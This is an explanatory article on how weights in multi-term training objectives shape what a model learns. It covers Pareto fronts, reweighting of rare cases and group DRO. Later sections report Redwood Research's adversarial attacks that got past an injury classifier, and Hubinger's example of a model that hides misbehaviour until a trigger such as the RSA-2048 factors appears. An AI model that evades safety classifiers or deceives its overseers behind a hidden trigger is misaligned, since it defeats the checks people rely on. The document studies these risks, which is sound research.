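# Training objectives with several terms: how the weights decide which criterion a model learns

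## What a training objective with several terms is

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve a single score. But developers usually want several things from the same model. A medical classifier, for example, should be right about ordinary patients and also catch a rare disease. The standard way to combine these goals into one score is to write a formula for each, multiply each formula by a number, and add the results. The sum is called a multi-term objective or composite loss, and the multiplying numbers are its weights. If the weights are poorly balanced, the total can keep improving while the model meets one goal at the expense of the others.

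Training objectives with several terms are widely used. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys their uses, which include vision systems that must outline objects and estimate their depth at the same time, and language models that should be helpful, harmless and honest.

### Loss, gradient and training step

A loss is a formula that takes a model's parameters and returns one number for how badly the model does on a set of data. For a model that predicts a quantity, the loss might be the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. For a model that predicts the next word, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls.

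Nudge one parameter up by a tiny amount and the loss changes a little; the ratio of the two changes is the slope of the loss for that parameter. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the parameters. It gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and how steeply it rises. A training step moves the parameters the opposite way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent.

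Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson for beginners, works through a case with only two parameters, the slope and the height of a straight line that has to fit some data. Both start at zero, where the loss is 303.71 and the gradient is (−119.7, −34.3). With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step moves the slope to 1.2 and the height to 0.34, and the loss drops to 170.84. Four more steps bring it down to 42.17, each gaining less than the one before. (The lesson calls the slope parameter a "weight", as much of the field does. That is a different thing from the weights of a multi-term objective, which a developer normally sets by hand.)

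The review *Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a small step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. For the first step in Google's example, this estimate is 155, while the actual drop is 133. The estimate is too high because the loss surface flattens along the step. If the learning rate is small enough and the gradient is not zero, the loss has to fall. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) cautions that this guarantee is local and that the combined effect of many steps is not obvious, which matters a good deal for objectives with several terms.

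### Why developers add the terms up

The update rule has room for one gradient. Two losses have two, and these will in general point in different directions, so something has to merge them. The weighted sum is the simplest way to do it:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂

The gradient of the weighted sum w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ is w₁∇L₁ + w₂∇L₂. Each step therefore combines the steps that the two losses would produce separately, and the rest of the training procedure can stay the same. Researchers call this linear scalarization, and Chen and colleagues attribute its popularity to its simplicity. However, the guarantee of progress applies only to the sum. With both weights at 1, a step that cuts L₁ by 0.5 and raises L₂ by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.4, and a plot of the total doesn't show that L₂ rose.

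A single number also settles comparisons that a pair of numbers leaves open. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, Zinkevich describes a product team with two versions of a system. One has 1 million daily users and earns $4 million a day; the other has 2 million daily users and earns $2 million a day. A team running either version would be unlikely to switch to the other, because each number reflects a risk the team worries about and forecasts of both may be wrong. People can leave such a comparison unresolved, but gradient descent has to move in some direction at each step. A weighted sum resolves it by expressing one quantity in units of the other. If a daily user counts for more than $2 a day, the second version scores higher.

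Developers of large language models use such sums routinely. The Chinese company DeepSeek documents one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In outline, the objective for the first and longest phase of training is

L = L_next + 0.3 L_ahead + 0.0001 L_balance

The main term scores the model on predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The second term scores it on predicting the token after that, and its weight drops from 0.3 to 0.1 once the learning rate begins to fall. The network sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, and the third term penalizes extreme imbalance in how the tokens of a single sequence are spread across them.

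The two smaller terms are means to something else, and neither stands for anything a user would ask for. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains the look-ahead term, which DeepSeek had already used in an earlier model, as a way to learn more from the same amount of data. The balance term keeps the machinery working properly. A weight of 0.0001 does not by itself show that a term has little influence, because the weight multiplies a quantity that has its own scale.

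In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings are called rewards and, unlike with losses, higher is better. Two rewards can be combined in a weighted sum, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, most existing methods that merge the objectives into one reward use a weighted sum because it is simple. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind ChatGPT's reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company says that the choice of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes how the trained model behaves.

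### Criterion, term, weight and metric

A criterion is what the developer wants, stated in ordinary language, such as "handle the rare cases correctly". A term is the formula that stands for that criterion in the objective, and the two are easy to confuse. A weight is the number that multiplies the term. A metric measures the criterion on data that the model never saw in training, and training does not optimize it directly.

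The glossary in Zinkevich's guide distinguishes metrics from objectives more loosely. It defines a metric as any number "that you care about", whether or not anyone optimizes it, and an objective as the metric that the algorithm optimizes. The stricter usage, which keeps the two separate, is useful in practice because a number that is optimized directly is no longer independent evidence of how well the model does.

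The gap between term and metric exists partly because gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right, would be the natural thing to optimize in a classifier, but its slope is zero almost everywhere because a tiny change in one parameter usually flips no answer from wrong to right. Training therefore needs a smooth substitute, such as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. According to a Manning book on machine learning design, a loss usually has to be differentiable, which narrows the choice of formulas, so developers assess the finished model with separate metrics. The substitute and the metric can then move separately. For example, if a model raises its probability for a correct yes-or-no answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss falls but accuracy stays the same.

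### Two models and one weight

Two trained models differ in how they handle a dataset in which 1% of the cases are rare but important and the rest are common.

| Model | Common cases right | Rare cases right | Average accuracy | Mistakes per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 20% | 98.2% | 99 common, 80 rare |
| B | 97% | 90% | 96.9% | 297 common, 10 rare |

A has the higher average accuracy, although it gets four out of five rare cases wrong. The numbers are invented, but real systems show the same pattern. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a subgroup on which a medical model reached an accuracy of 0.91 but caught only 15% of the positive cases. It was right on 98% of the negatives, and these three figures imply that roughly one case in twelve was positive. A model that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate.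 In face analysis, *CIFA* (2026) found that one model had an accuracy of 92.34% overall on one dataset and 65.91% on the worst subgroup.

Now score A and B with a multi-term objective instead of average accuracy:

common error + λ × rare error

The weight on the first term is 1, so λ (lambda) is the only weight left to choose. Model A scores 0.01 + 0.80λ and model B scores 0.03 + 0.10λ. The two are equal when 0.70λ = 0.02, which gives a λ of about 0.029. Above that value, B has the lower, better score. The plain average over all cases multiplies common error by 0.99 and rare error by 0.01, which is equivalent to a λ of 0.01/0.99, or about 0.010. This is below the threshold, so the average favors A. A developer who uses the plain average has therefore also chosen a weight, and its value depends on how often rare cases appear in the data.

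Although the threshold of 0.029 is small, B comes out ahead only if a rare mistake counts for more than a common one. In the table, over 10,000 cases, B makes 198 more common mistakes than A and 70 fewer rare ones, or about 2.8 extra common mistakes for each rare one avoided. Anyone who thinks a rare mistake is at least three times as bad as a common one should therefore prefer B. The plain average counts the two kinds of mistake equally, while setting λ to 1 treats one rare mistake as equal to 99 common ones. Any of these positions can be reasonable (for a dangerous disease, the last may well be right), but we can't tell which one a developer has taken from the value of λ alone. We also need to know whether the terms measure rates or counts, and how common the rare cases are.

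### The Pareto front

Neither A nor B is better on both kinds of case. A third model, C, that is right on 96% of common cases and 85% of rare ones would be worse than B on both, so there would be no reason to choose it, however much rare cases matter. Removing every model like C leaves the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) states this in terms of risk, saying that any model that reduces one risk relative to a model on the front must increase another. A and B are both on the front, provided that no available model does at least as well as either of them on both kinds of case and better on one.

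Early in training, a model is usually far from the Pareto front and can improve on every term at once. The choice of weights starts to hurt later, when improving one term means worsening another. Zinkevich describes the same pattern in whole products: early in a project, all the metrics tend to rise together, including those nobody optimizes, and trade-offs appear only when gains become harder to find.

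A model that minimizes a weighted sum, with every weight above zero, lies on the Pareto front for the terms in that sum, because a model that did better on one term and no worse on the rest would have a lower sum. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) states this for losses on different groups of people. It also states that if the losses are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and at least one is strictly convex, varying the weights reaches every point on the front or comes arbitrarily close to it. The losses of deep networks are not convex in the parameters, so there may be some trade-offs that no fixed weights can reach.

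On the parts of the front that the weighted sum can reach, it selects points by the front's slope. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains this for a structural engineering problem in which designers trade the amount of material in a beam against its flexibility. The same relation holds in the running example, where moving from A to B adds 0.02 of common error and removes 0.70 of rare error. That ratio, 1 to 35, is the threshold of 0.029. The weight therefore sets how much common error a developer will accept for a given reduction in rare error.

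### Choosing a model and steering one

All of this assumes that A and B already exist. With two finished models, a developer can measure the four error rates, pick a λ and see which model scores better, then choose again with a different λ without training anything new. In training, the developer has to pick λ before anyone knows where the front lies or the exchange rates along it. Training then applies the weight to smooth stand-ins for the error rates, one local step at a time, so a λ of 0.03 doesn't guarantee that it will end at B. It could end at A, somewhere between the two, or at a model like C.

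The beam designers had this difficulty in a problem much smaller than a neural network. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* reports a lack of control over which local part of the front a given weight leads to. It attributes some of the poor designs to the solver settling in a bad local optimum, rather than to the weighted sum. For deep learning, Chen and colleagues write that weighting the objectives directly often produces solutions that don't match the preferences the weights were meant to express. A developer could try fifty values of λ on a small problem and keep the best result, but with a large network each new value requires another expensive training run.

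## How a term for rare cases is built

In the running example, λ multiplied the error rate on rare cases. Training uses losses on individual examples, so a developer who has chosen λ still has to convert it into a form the training procedure can use. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 training examples are rare. The developer can multiply the losses of those 100, show them more often, change the shape of the loss, or train on whichever group the model does worst on. Each method implicitly sets how many common mistakes count as much as one rare mistake, and the developer may never have worked out that number.

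### Weighting by inverse frequency

The simplest method gives every example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group:

w_g = N / (G × n_g)

Here N is the number of examples, G the number of groups and n_g the number of examples in group g. A common example gets a weight of about 0.505 and a rare one a weight of 50, which is 99 times as much. The two groups then count equally in the total, so λ is 1. Model B does much better than model A, with 0.13 against 0.81.

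A much smaller correction is enough to favor B. If a rare example weighs r times as much as a common one, λ equals r/99, and B overtakes A once r reaches about 2.8. A milder version of the method divides by the square root of the group's size. This gives an r of about 10 and a λ of about 0.1, which still favors B.

Large weights also magnify the effect of any oddities in the few rare examples. One mislabeled rare case counts as much in training as 99 correctly labeled common ones. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained a model on chest scans in which the smallest group, women with squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, had five training examples. With a standard weighted loss, the model reached an F1 of 0.25 on that group. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model catches most of the cases and raises few false alarms.)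 A larger weight makes those five scans count for more, but it adds no information about how the disease looks in other patients.

### Showing rare examples more often

A developer can draw a rare example 99 times as often instead of multiplying its loss by 99. The two methods give the same gradient direction on average, but their individual steps differ a lot. Training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, and a random batch of 100 contains no rare examples 37% of the time. With loss weights, those steps use only common examples, and the other steps depend heavily on the few rare examples in the batch. If the developer draws equally from the two groups, every batch has about 50 rare examples.

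Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, treat these as two separate decisions. In their setup, a batch contains b_g examples from group g, and the procedure averages the gradients within each group before applying the loss weights:

gradient estimate = Σ w_g × (average gradient of the b_g examples from group g)

Because of that averaging, drawing more examples from a group leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It only makes the estimate less noisy:

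variance of the estimate = Σ w_g² v_g² / b_g

Here v_g² measures how much the gradients of single examples vary within the group. For a fixed batch size, the variance is lowest when b_g is proportional to w_g × v_g. If both groups in the running example have a loss weight of ½ and the same v_g, a batch of 99 common examples and one rare one has 25 times the variance of a batch with 50 of each.

The effect of a sampling weight depends on how the code averages the loss, a detail that is easy to overlook. If the code takes a plain average over the whole batch, drawing rare examples more often changes the objective. If it averages within groups first, the objective stays the same and only the noise changes. Doubling both the sampling rate and the loss weight of the rare cases might therefore roughly quadruple their influence with a plain average, but only double it with group averages.

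The best loss weight and the best sampling weight can even favor different data sources. In one of the simulations by Salmani and colleagues, the second of two sources had much noisier labels and more spread-out inputs. Their method put more loss weight on the clean source and drew more examples from the noisy one. For linear regression, they show that the ideal loss weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the label noise. This is awkward for rare cases, whose labels may well be the least reliable. However, the result assumes that the same underlying relation holds in both sources. If the rare cases follow a different rule, the model will fail to learn it when their weight is reduced.

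The study's tests are small. The largest used a network with one hidden layer on images of handwritten digits, where adjusting the loss weights helped and adjusting the sampling seemed to have no effect. The distinction between the two weights follows from the formulas, not the tests, but how much a large model would gain from setting them separately is still unknown.

### Focal loss and logit adjustment

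Both methods so far need to know which examples are rare. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, uses the model's own performance instead. If p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ × log p

With γ = 0, the focal loss is the ordinary loss. With γ = 2, a common choice, the extra factor is 0.01 for an example at p = 0.9 and 0.64 for one at p = 0.2, so examples the model already gets right add little to the loss. In a batch with 99 common examples at p = 0.9 and one rare example at p = 0.2, the rare example contributes 13% of the ordinary loss and 91% of the focal loss.

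That works as long as the rare cases are also the ones the model gets wrong. Suppose two of the common examples are also at 0.2, perhaps because someone mislabeled them. The rare example's share of the focal loss then drops to 32%, and most of the training effort goes into those two examples. Focal loss can still be an easy way to improve results when the groups are unknown. In the chest scan study, it raised the F1 for women with squamous cell carcinoma from 0.25 to 0.46.

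Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds the frequencies into the model's scores. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities. During training, logit adjustment adds the logarithm of each answer's frequency π to its score s:

loss = −log [ exp(s_y + log π_y) / Σ_k exp(s_k + log π_k) ]

Here y is the right answer and k runs over all the answers. In the running example, if "rare disease" is one of two possible answers, the adjustment gives the other one a lead of log 99, or about 4.6. The raw score for the disease has to exceed the other answer's by about 4.6 to reach a probability of 50%. The developer drops the adjustment once training ends.

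In effect, the model reports the disease when its estimated probability exceeds 1%, rather than the 50% an ordinary classifier requires. A threshold of 1% is right for someone who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so logit adjustment has the same effect as setting λ = 1. A related method by Cao and colleagues (2019) requires the right answer's score to exceed the others by a margin, which is larger for smaller classes. With 100 rare examples and 9,900 common ones, the rare class's margin is about three times as large. Both methods adjust for how rare each answer is, so they can help with a rare disease but not with a common disease in a rare kind of patient.

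### Training on the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, handle that second situation by dropping the average over groups. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization or group DRO, looks for the parameters θ that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss on group g. An equivalent version uses weights q_g that are never negative and add up to one:

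min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

For a given model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, so the two problems have the same solution. The second version is easier to train with because the weights can move gradually. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, set out the loop for a variant with a more cautious group loss. With the plain group loss, it goes as follows:

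1. Compute the loss L_g of every group.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η_q × L_g), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model with the weighted gradient: θ_new = θ_old − η Σ q_g ∇L_g.

Suppose the weights start at 0.99 for the common group and 0.01 for the rare group, η_q is 0.1, and the losses stay fixed at A's errors of 0.01 and 0.80. Each round multiplies the ratio of rare weight to common weight by about 1.08. The two weights are equal after 58 rounds, and the rare group has 90% of the total after 86. In real training, the rare loss would fall as its weight grew, and the weights would shift back if the common loss became higher.

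Sagawa and colleagues used a dataset close to the running example, with 4,795 photographs of birds, of which only 56 show a water bird on a land background. A model trained on the average loss classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Group DRO reached 96.6% on average and 84.6% in the worst group, but only when the researchers also kept the model from fitting its training data perfectly. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where blond men made up less than 1% of the training images, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%.

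With group DRO, the developer no longer picks λ. But someone has to define the groups and label every training example with its group, and those decisions now determine whose errors count.

### When the rare cases crowd out the rest

Suppose a model D is right on 91% of both common and rare cases. Its worst-group error is 9%, compared with 10% for B, so group DRO ranks D above B. Over 10,000 cases, D makes 594 more mistakes than B on common cases and one fewer on rare ones. Hardly anyone would choose D, but an objective that depends only on the worst group's error doesn't count errors in another group until that group becomes the worst.

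Something similar can happen to the weights during training. If one group keeps the highest loss whatever the model does, its weight grows until the others have almost none. Johnny and colleagues say that this collapse occurs on small datasets when the weights move quickly. They add a penalty to the training loss:

Σ w_g L_g + α × KL(w ‖ u)

Here w_g is the weight of group g, and the KL divergence measures how far the weights w are from equal weights u. The divergence is zero when all groups have the same weight. α sets the strength of the penalty.

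For the task with the eight combinations of sex and diagnosis, the average F1 was highest at α = 0.5, where it reached 0.815, compared with 0.804 without the penalty. For women with squamous cell carcinoma, the F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.64. But α = 0.1 and α = 0.3 did worse than no penalty, with average F1 scores of 0.759 and 0.787.

Under the formulas as printed, the penalty should have no effect on the group weights or the model's parameters, because the update for the group weights does not include it and it does not depend on the parameters. The code may differ from the formulas, but the paper doesn't show the group weights, which would reveal whether the penalty changed them. With 155 validation scans spread over eight groups, the variation in the results could be chance.

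For the penalty to work, it has to enter the choice of weights. If the weights maximize Σ w_g L_g − α × KL(w ‖ u), the solution is

w_g proportional to exp(L_g / α)

If model A's errors are used as the losses, the rare cases get 83% of the weight when α is 0.5 and more than 99.9% when α is 0.1. As α grows, the weights approach equality and λ approaches 1. This limit matches ordinary training on the average loss only if the groups are the same size, although the paper describes it as a return to ordinary training.

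Small batches can cause the opposite problem, where a method meant to protect rare groups lowers their weight because they are missing from most batches. The scan study used batches of eight, so if these were drawn at random, one of the five women with squamous cell carcinoma would appear in only about one batch in 19. In the others, the update counts the group's loss as zero, so its weight shrinks relative to the groups that are present.

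Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, list this sensitivity to batches among five faults of the standard update. They also object that the update has no memory of which groups have been hard for a long time, and that it can raise one group's weight only by lowering others. They trained Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO lowered F1 for the main categories by an average of 1.91 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

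Their own version tracks a running average of each group's loss and converts these averages into multipliers between one and an upper limit, so no group's loss is scaled down. The easier groups still lose some relative influence, because the hard groups' gradients get larger while theirs stay the same. The method improved on ordinary fine-tuning at all four model sizes, by about one point on average.

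A group may also have the highest loss because its data don't allow better predictions. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, encountered this problem with patients who had undergone different medical tests. Patients with less informative tests are harder to diagnose, however much weight they are given. They therefore compare groups by excess loss, L_g − L_g*, where L_g* is the lowest loss that the type of model could reach on that group. Suppose no model could get below 9% error on the rare cases or 1% on the common ones. B is then one percentage point above the minimum on rare cases and two above it on common cases, so training should shift weight to the common ones.

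Subtracting a constant from a loss leaves its gradient unchanged, so using excess loss affects training only when the weights depend on the losses. Estimating L_g* is difficult, and an estimate that is too high hides a real shortfall. Konti and colleagues estimate it by training separate models on each group and, in most of their experiments, subtracting a safety margin that is larger for smaller groups. Together with a new model design, this cut worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods, mainly where the groups differed in achievable loss or had too little data to learn from alone.

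### Rare cases that are missing from the data

All of these methods change how much existing examples count, so none can help with a kind of case that is absent from the training set. Johnny and colleagues draw the same conclusion from an experiment that doesn't test it. Every method scored near zero on COVID scans from one hospital, but their table lists 39 of these scans in the training set and none in the validation set, so no model could have scored above zero.

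The alternative is to create the missing cases. Adversarial training searches for inputs on which the model fails and then trains on them. Zhang and colleagues turned one version of this into a two-term loss in 2019, under the name TRADES:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ near x of ℓ(f(x), f(x′))

The first term scores the model's answer f(x) on an image x against the correct label y. The second penalizes the difference between f(x) and f(x′), where x′ is a slightly altered version of x chosen to make that difference as large as possible. The training procedure finds x′ by taking several small steps in the direction that increases the difference, while keeping every pixel close to its original value.

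On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, raising the weight β from 1 to 6 lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised its accuracy on images altered by an attacker from 49.1% to 56.6%. Accuracy on altered images depends on the strength of the attack, and a stronger set of attacks published in 2020 reduced the 56.6% to about 53%. TRADES also protects only against small changes to images already in the data, so it doesn't cover unusual scenes that are missing from the data.

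### Redwood's attempt to eliminate a failure

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) removed that restriction and allowed any input. The researchers, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, needed a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe and chose a story generator adding an injury to a character, which it should never do. The generator read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely each proposal was to add an injury and blocked it if the score was too high.

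Human contractors labeled 166,210 story snippets for the first version of the classifier, and about 10% contained injuries. The team showed those up to five times as often in training. In a preliminary test, this had improved performance, but not by a statistically significant amount. Then came three rounds of attacks, with retraining after each one:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the classifier scored below 5%, which gave 1,492 training snippets.
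- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, and contractors labeled the ones that got past the classifier. This added 12,514 snippets.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements, for another 4,904.

To keep the comparison fair, the team removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time.

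The attacks did become harder. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The team also tested both classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that weren't designed as attacks, 2,447 of which contained injuries. Each classifier missed two of these.

The low miss rate came mostly from a strict threshold. The final classifier blocked anything with a score above 0.18%. If its scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would weight a missed injury about 550 times as heavily as a false alarm. The filter blocked roughly a quarter of harmless snippets, yet human raters found its output about as good as the unfiltered text, because the generator could always produce another sentence. Such a strict threshold would do more harm in medicine, where every false alarm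 concerns a real patient.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes. Follow-up tests gave worse results. A researcher spent about 40 minutes with the attack tool and produced a completion in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The team also found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At a threshold of 50%, it judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples harmless, although most such examples contained injuries.

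Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive. It suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the attacks. The team thought a larger model, more frequent retraining and more blatant examples might all have helped, so it didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The team then moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

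### What an average can guarantee

Paul Christiano, who proposed the Redwood project, had earlier suggested separating performance, which needs to be good on average, from acceptability, which is required every time. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) builds on this and quotes Christiano's two conditions for a useful definition of "acceptable". The first is that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average. The second is that requiring acceptable behavior should not make a hard problem much harder. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing counts as acceptable, but deceiving the developer would not.

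The obvious approach is to add a term for acceptability to the loss. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this but argues that it isn't enough by itself. The argument has four steps:

1. Training reduces the average of the term over the training inputs.
2. A low average limits how often the model misbehaves on inputs from the same source, and guarantees nothing about inputs from elsewhere.
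3. After deployment, the model will meet inputs that differ from those in training.
4. In some settings, a single failure can do irreversible harm.

It follows that a low value of the term can't establish that the model will always behave acceptably.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. They apply even to group DRO, which minimizes the highest of several average losses, each taken over a predefined group.

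Even without the third step, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably n times in training and will act m times after deployment, under exactly the same conditions. If every failure rate was equally likely at the outset, the chance of at least one failure after deployment is m/(n + m + 1). After 100,000 trials without a failure, that is about 1% for 1,000 further uses and 91% for a million. Hubinger acknowledges that this starting assumption is pessimistic. Good reasons to expect failures to be very unlikely would lower both figures.

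Developers can respond to the third step by searching for the unfamiliar inputs, as Redwood did. Hubinger argues that such a search can fail, using Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Nobody had factored it when Hubinger wrote, so no adversary could have produced the input that triggers the failure, but the model could easily check the factors if they appeared. This example assumes a model that deliberately hides its behavior. The four steps need a much weaker assumption, because an ordinary model can fail on an unfamiliar input without hiding anything.

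Another reply is to keep training after deployment, so that the model adapts when its inputs change. Christiano argues that this can work when no small number of decisions matters much, because the mistakes made along the way then do little harm and an average is the right thing to optimize. Hubinger answers that a deployed system will still face situations in which a bad action can't be undone, although continued training might increase the number of bad actions it takes to reach that point. They therefore disagree mostly about the fourth step, and the answer depends on the application. A film recommender can recover from almost any single mistake, but a power grid controller may not be able to.

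Christiano proposes making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing an actual input. In Hubinger's version of this idea, an overseer estimates how likely the model is to misbehave in that situation, and the training loss penalizes that estimate. Without an actual input, the overseer has to predict the model's behavior without observing it. That would take tools for understanding a model's internal workings, and Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without them.

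## What it means for one term to dominate

Inverse-frequency weights, focal loss and group DRO all aim to give rare cases more influence over training. It is easy to misjudge how much influence a term has, because its weight is only one of four quantities that can pass for it. The others are shares:

- The loss share is the value of the weighted term as a fraction of the total loss.
- The gradient share is the size of the term's weighted gradient as a fraction of the summed sizes for all the terms.
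- The share of the improvement is how much of what training achieves goes to the criterion behind the term.

A term dominates if it determines most of what training changes, at the expense of the other terms. Its share of the improvement is the closest measure of this, but a developer learns that share only after training. The weight, the loss share and the gradient share are available earlier, but each can be highest for a term that does not dominate.

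### Two terms that share one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and the objective

L(θ) = (a/2)(θ − 1)² + (b/2)(θ + 1)²

The first term is lowest at θ = 1 and the second at θ = −1, so no value of θ is best for both. Their slopes are a(θ − 1) and b(θ + 1). The total is lowest where the slopes cancel:

θ* = (a − b) / (a + b)

If a and b are equal, the minimum is at 0, halfway between the two terms' minima. If a = 100 and b = 1, it is at 99/101, or about 0.98. Both terms have a weight of 1 in each case. The table shows the second case from its start at θ = 0 to the minimum.

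| | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1 |
| Loss share at the start | 99% | 1% |
| Loss share at the end | 1% | 99% |
| Gradient share at the start | 99% | 1% |
| Gradient share at the end | 50% | 50% |
| Change in the term's loss | 50 to 0.02 | 0.5 to 1.96 |

Although the weights are equal throughout, the first term gets almost all the improvement it could have, while the second ends up nearly four times worse than it started. The second term makes up 99% of the final loss because training increased it to reduce the first, so a large share of the final loss doesn't mean that a term dominated.

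The equal gradient shares at the end are just as misleading. At any such minimum of a two-term objective, the weighted gradients have to cancel, so they are the same size no matter how uneven the outcome is. Gradient shares are therefore most informative early in training, while the model is still changing.

For one small step, the gradients do predict what happens to each term:

change in L_i ≈ −η ∇L_i · (w₁∇L₁ + w₂∇L₂)

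The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. At θ = 0, a step lowers the first term by about 9,900η and raises the second by about 99η. How a step changes a term depends on that term's own gradient and on the direction of the summed gradient, which comes almost entirely from the first term.

### Scale and units

The factor of 100 could come from the choice of units alone. Suppose both terms are squared distances, but the first is measured in millimeters and the second in centimeters. The same physical error is then 10 times as large a number in the first term, and 100 times as large once squared. Measuring both in centimeters makes a and b equal and moves the minimum from 0.98 to 0, although the criteria haven't changed.

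A weight of 100 on the second term has the same effect. With weights included, the minimum is at

θ* = (w₁a − w₂b) / (w₁a + w₂b)

so a weight matters only through its product with the scale of its term. The formula can't tell whether a is large because of the units or because the first criterion really is more sensitive to θ. The developer has to know that.

Physicists often face this problem when they train networks to simulate atoms. The networks predict the energy of a group of atoms, the force on each atom and the virial, a quantity related to pressure. *Neuroevolution machine learning potentials* (2021) adds up a weighted error for each and notes that the weights "clearly depend on the units". With energy and virial in electronvolts per atom and force in electronvolts per ångström, weights of 1 worked very well. If the researchers had recorded forces in thousandths of an electronvolt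 per ångström, they would have needed a force weight of 0.001 to keep the same balance.

Fixing the units doesn't fully determine what a weight means. In *From Energy–Force Weighting to Primal–Dual Optimization of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) fitted models of molten salt, water and silicon at many energy–force weights. At extreme weights, some models were worse on both energy and force than others in the same scan. The choice of solver also affected which models were on the Pareto front, even though each fit was a convex problem, which is much easier than training a deep network. They conclude that a weight identifies a model only together with the whole fitting procedure, including the scaling of the losses and the rule for when to stop.

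Averaging can also set the scale of a criterion without anyone choosing it. *Close the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* (2026) measured how much gradient different concepts received in satellite images that the model divides into 64 patches. Averaging the loss over patches distributed the gradient in proportion to area, so concepts covering only a few patches received little. This is the spatial version of the plain average in the running example.

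### Multiplying every weight by the same number

Doubling all the weights doubles the gradient of the sum without changing its direction. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) shows that under plain gradient descent, this is the same as doubling the learning rate. The minimum doesn't move. In the example with a = 100 and b = 1, the minimum is at 0 whether the weights are 1 and 100 or 0.01 and 1.

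The step size can still determine whether training reaches the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a start at θ = 0.5, weights of 1 and 100 give a first step of −1, and θ then alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 without settling. Weights of 0.01 and 1 have the same ratio but bring θ 2% closer to zero with every step. A developer who rebalances the terms by raising one weight to 100 may therefore need to lower the learning rate too.

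Many developers use an optimizer called Adam instead of plain gradient descent. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, it moves the parameter by

Δθ = −η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the weights grow by a factor c, both m and √v grow by c, and the factor cancels. Kingma and Ba point this out in *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method. With Adam, multiplying every weight by 100 therefore changes almost nothing, including the length of the steps.

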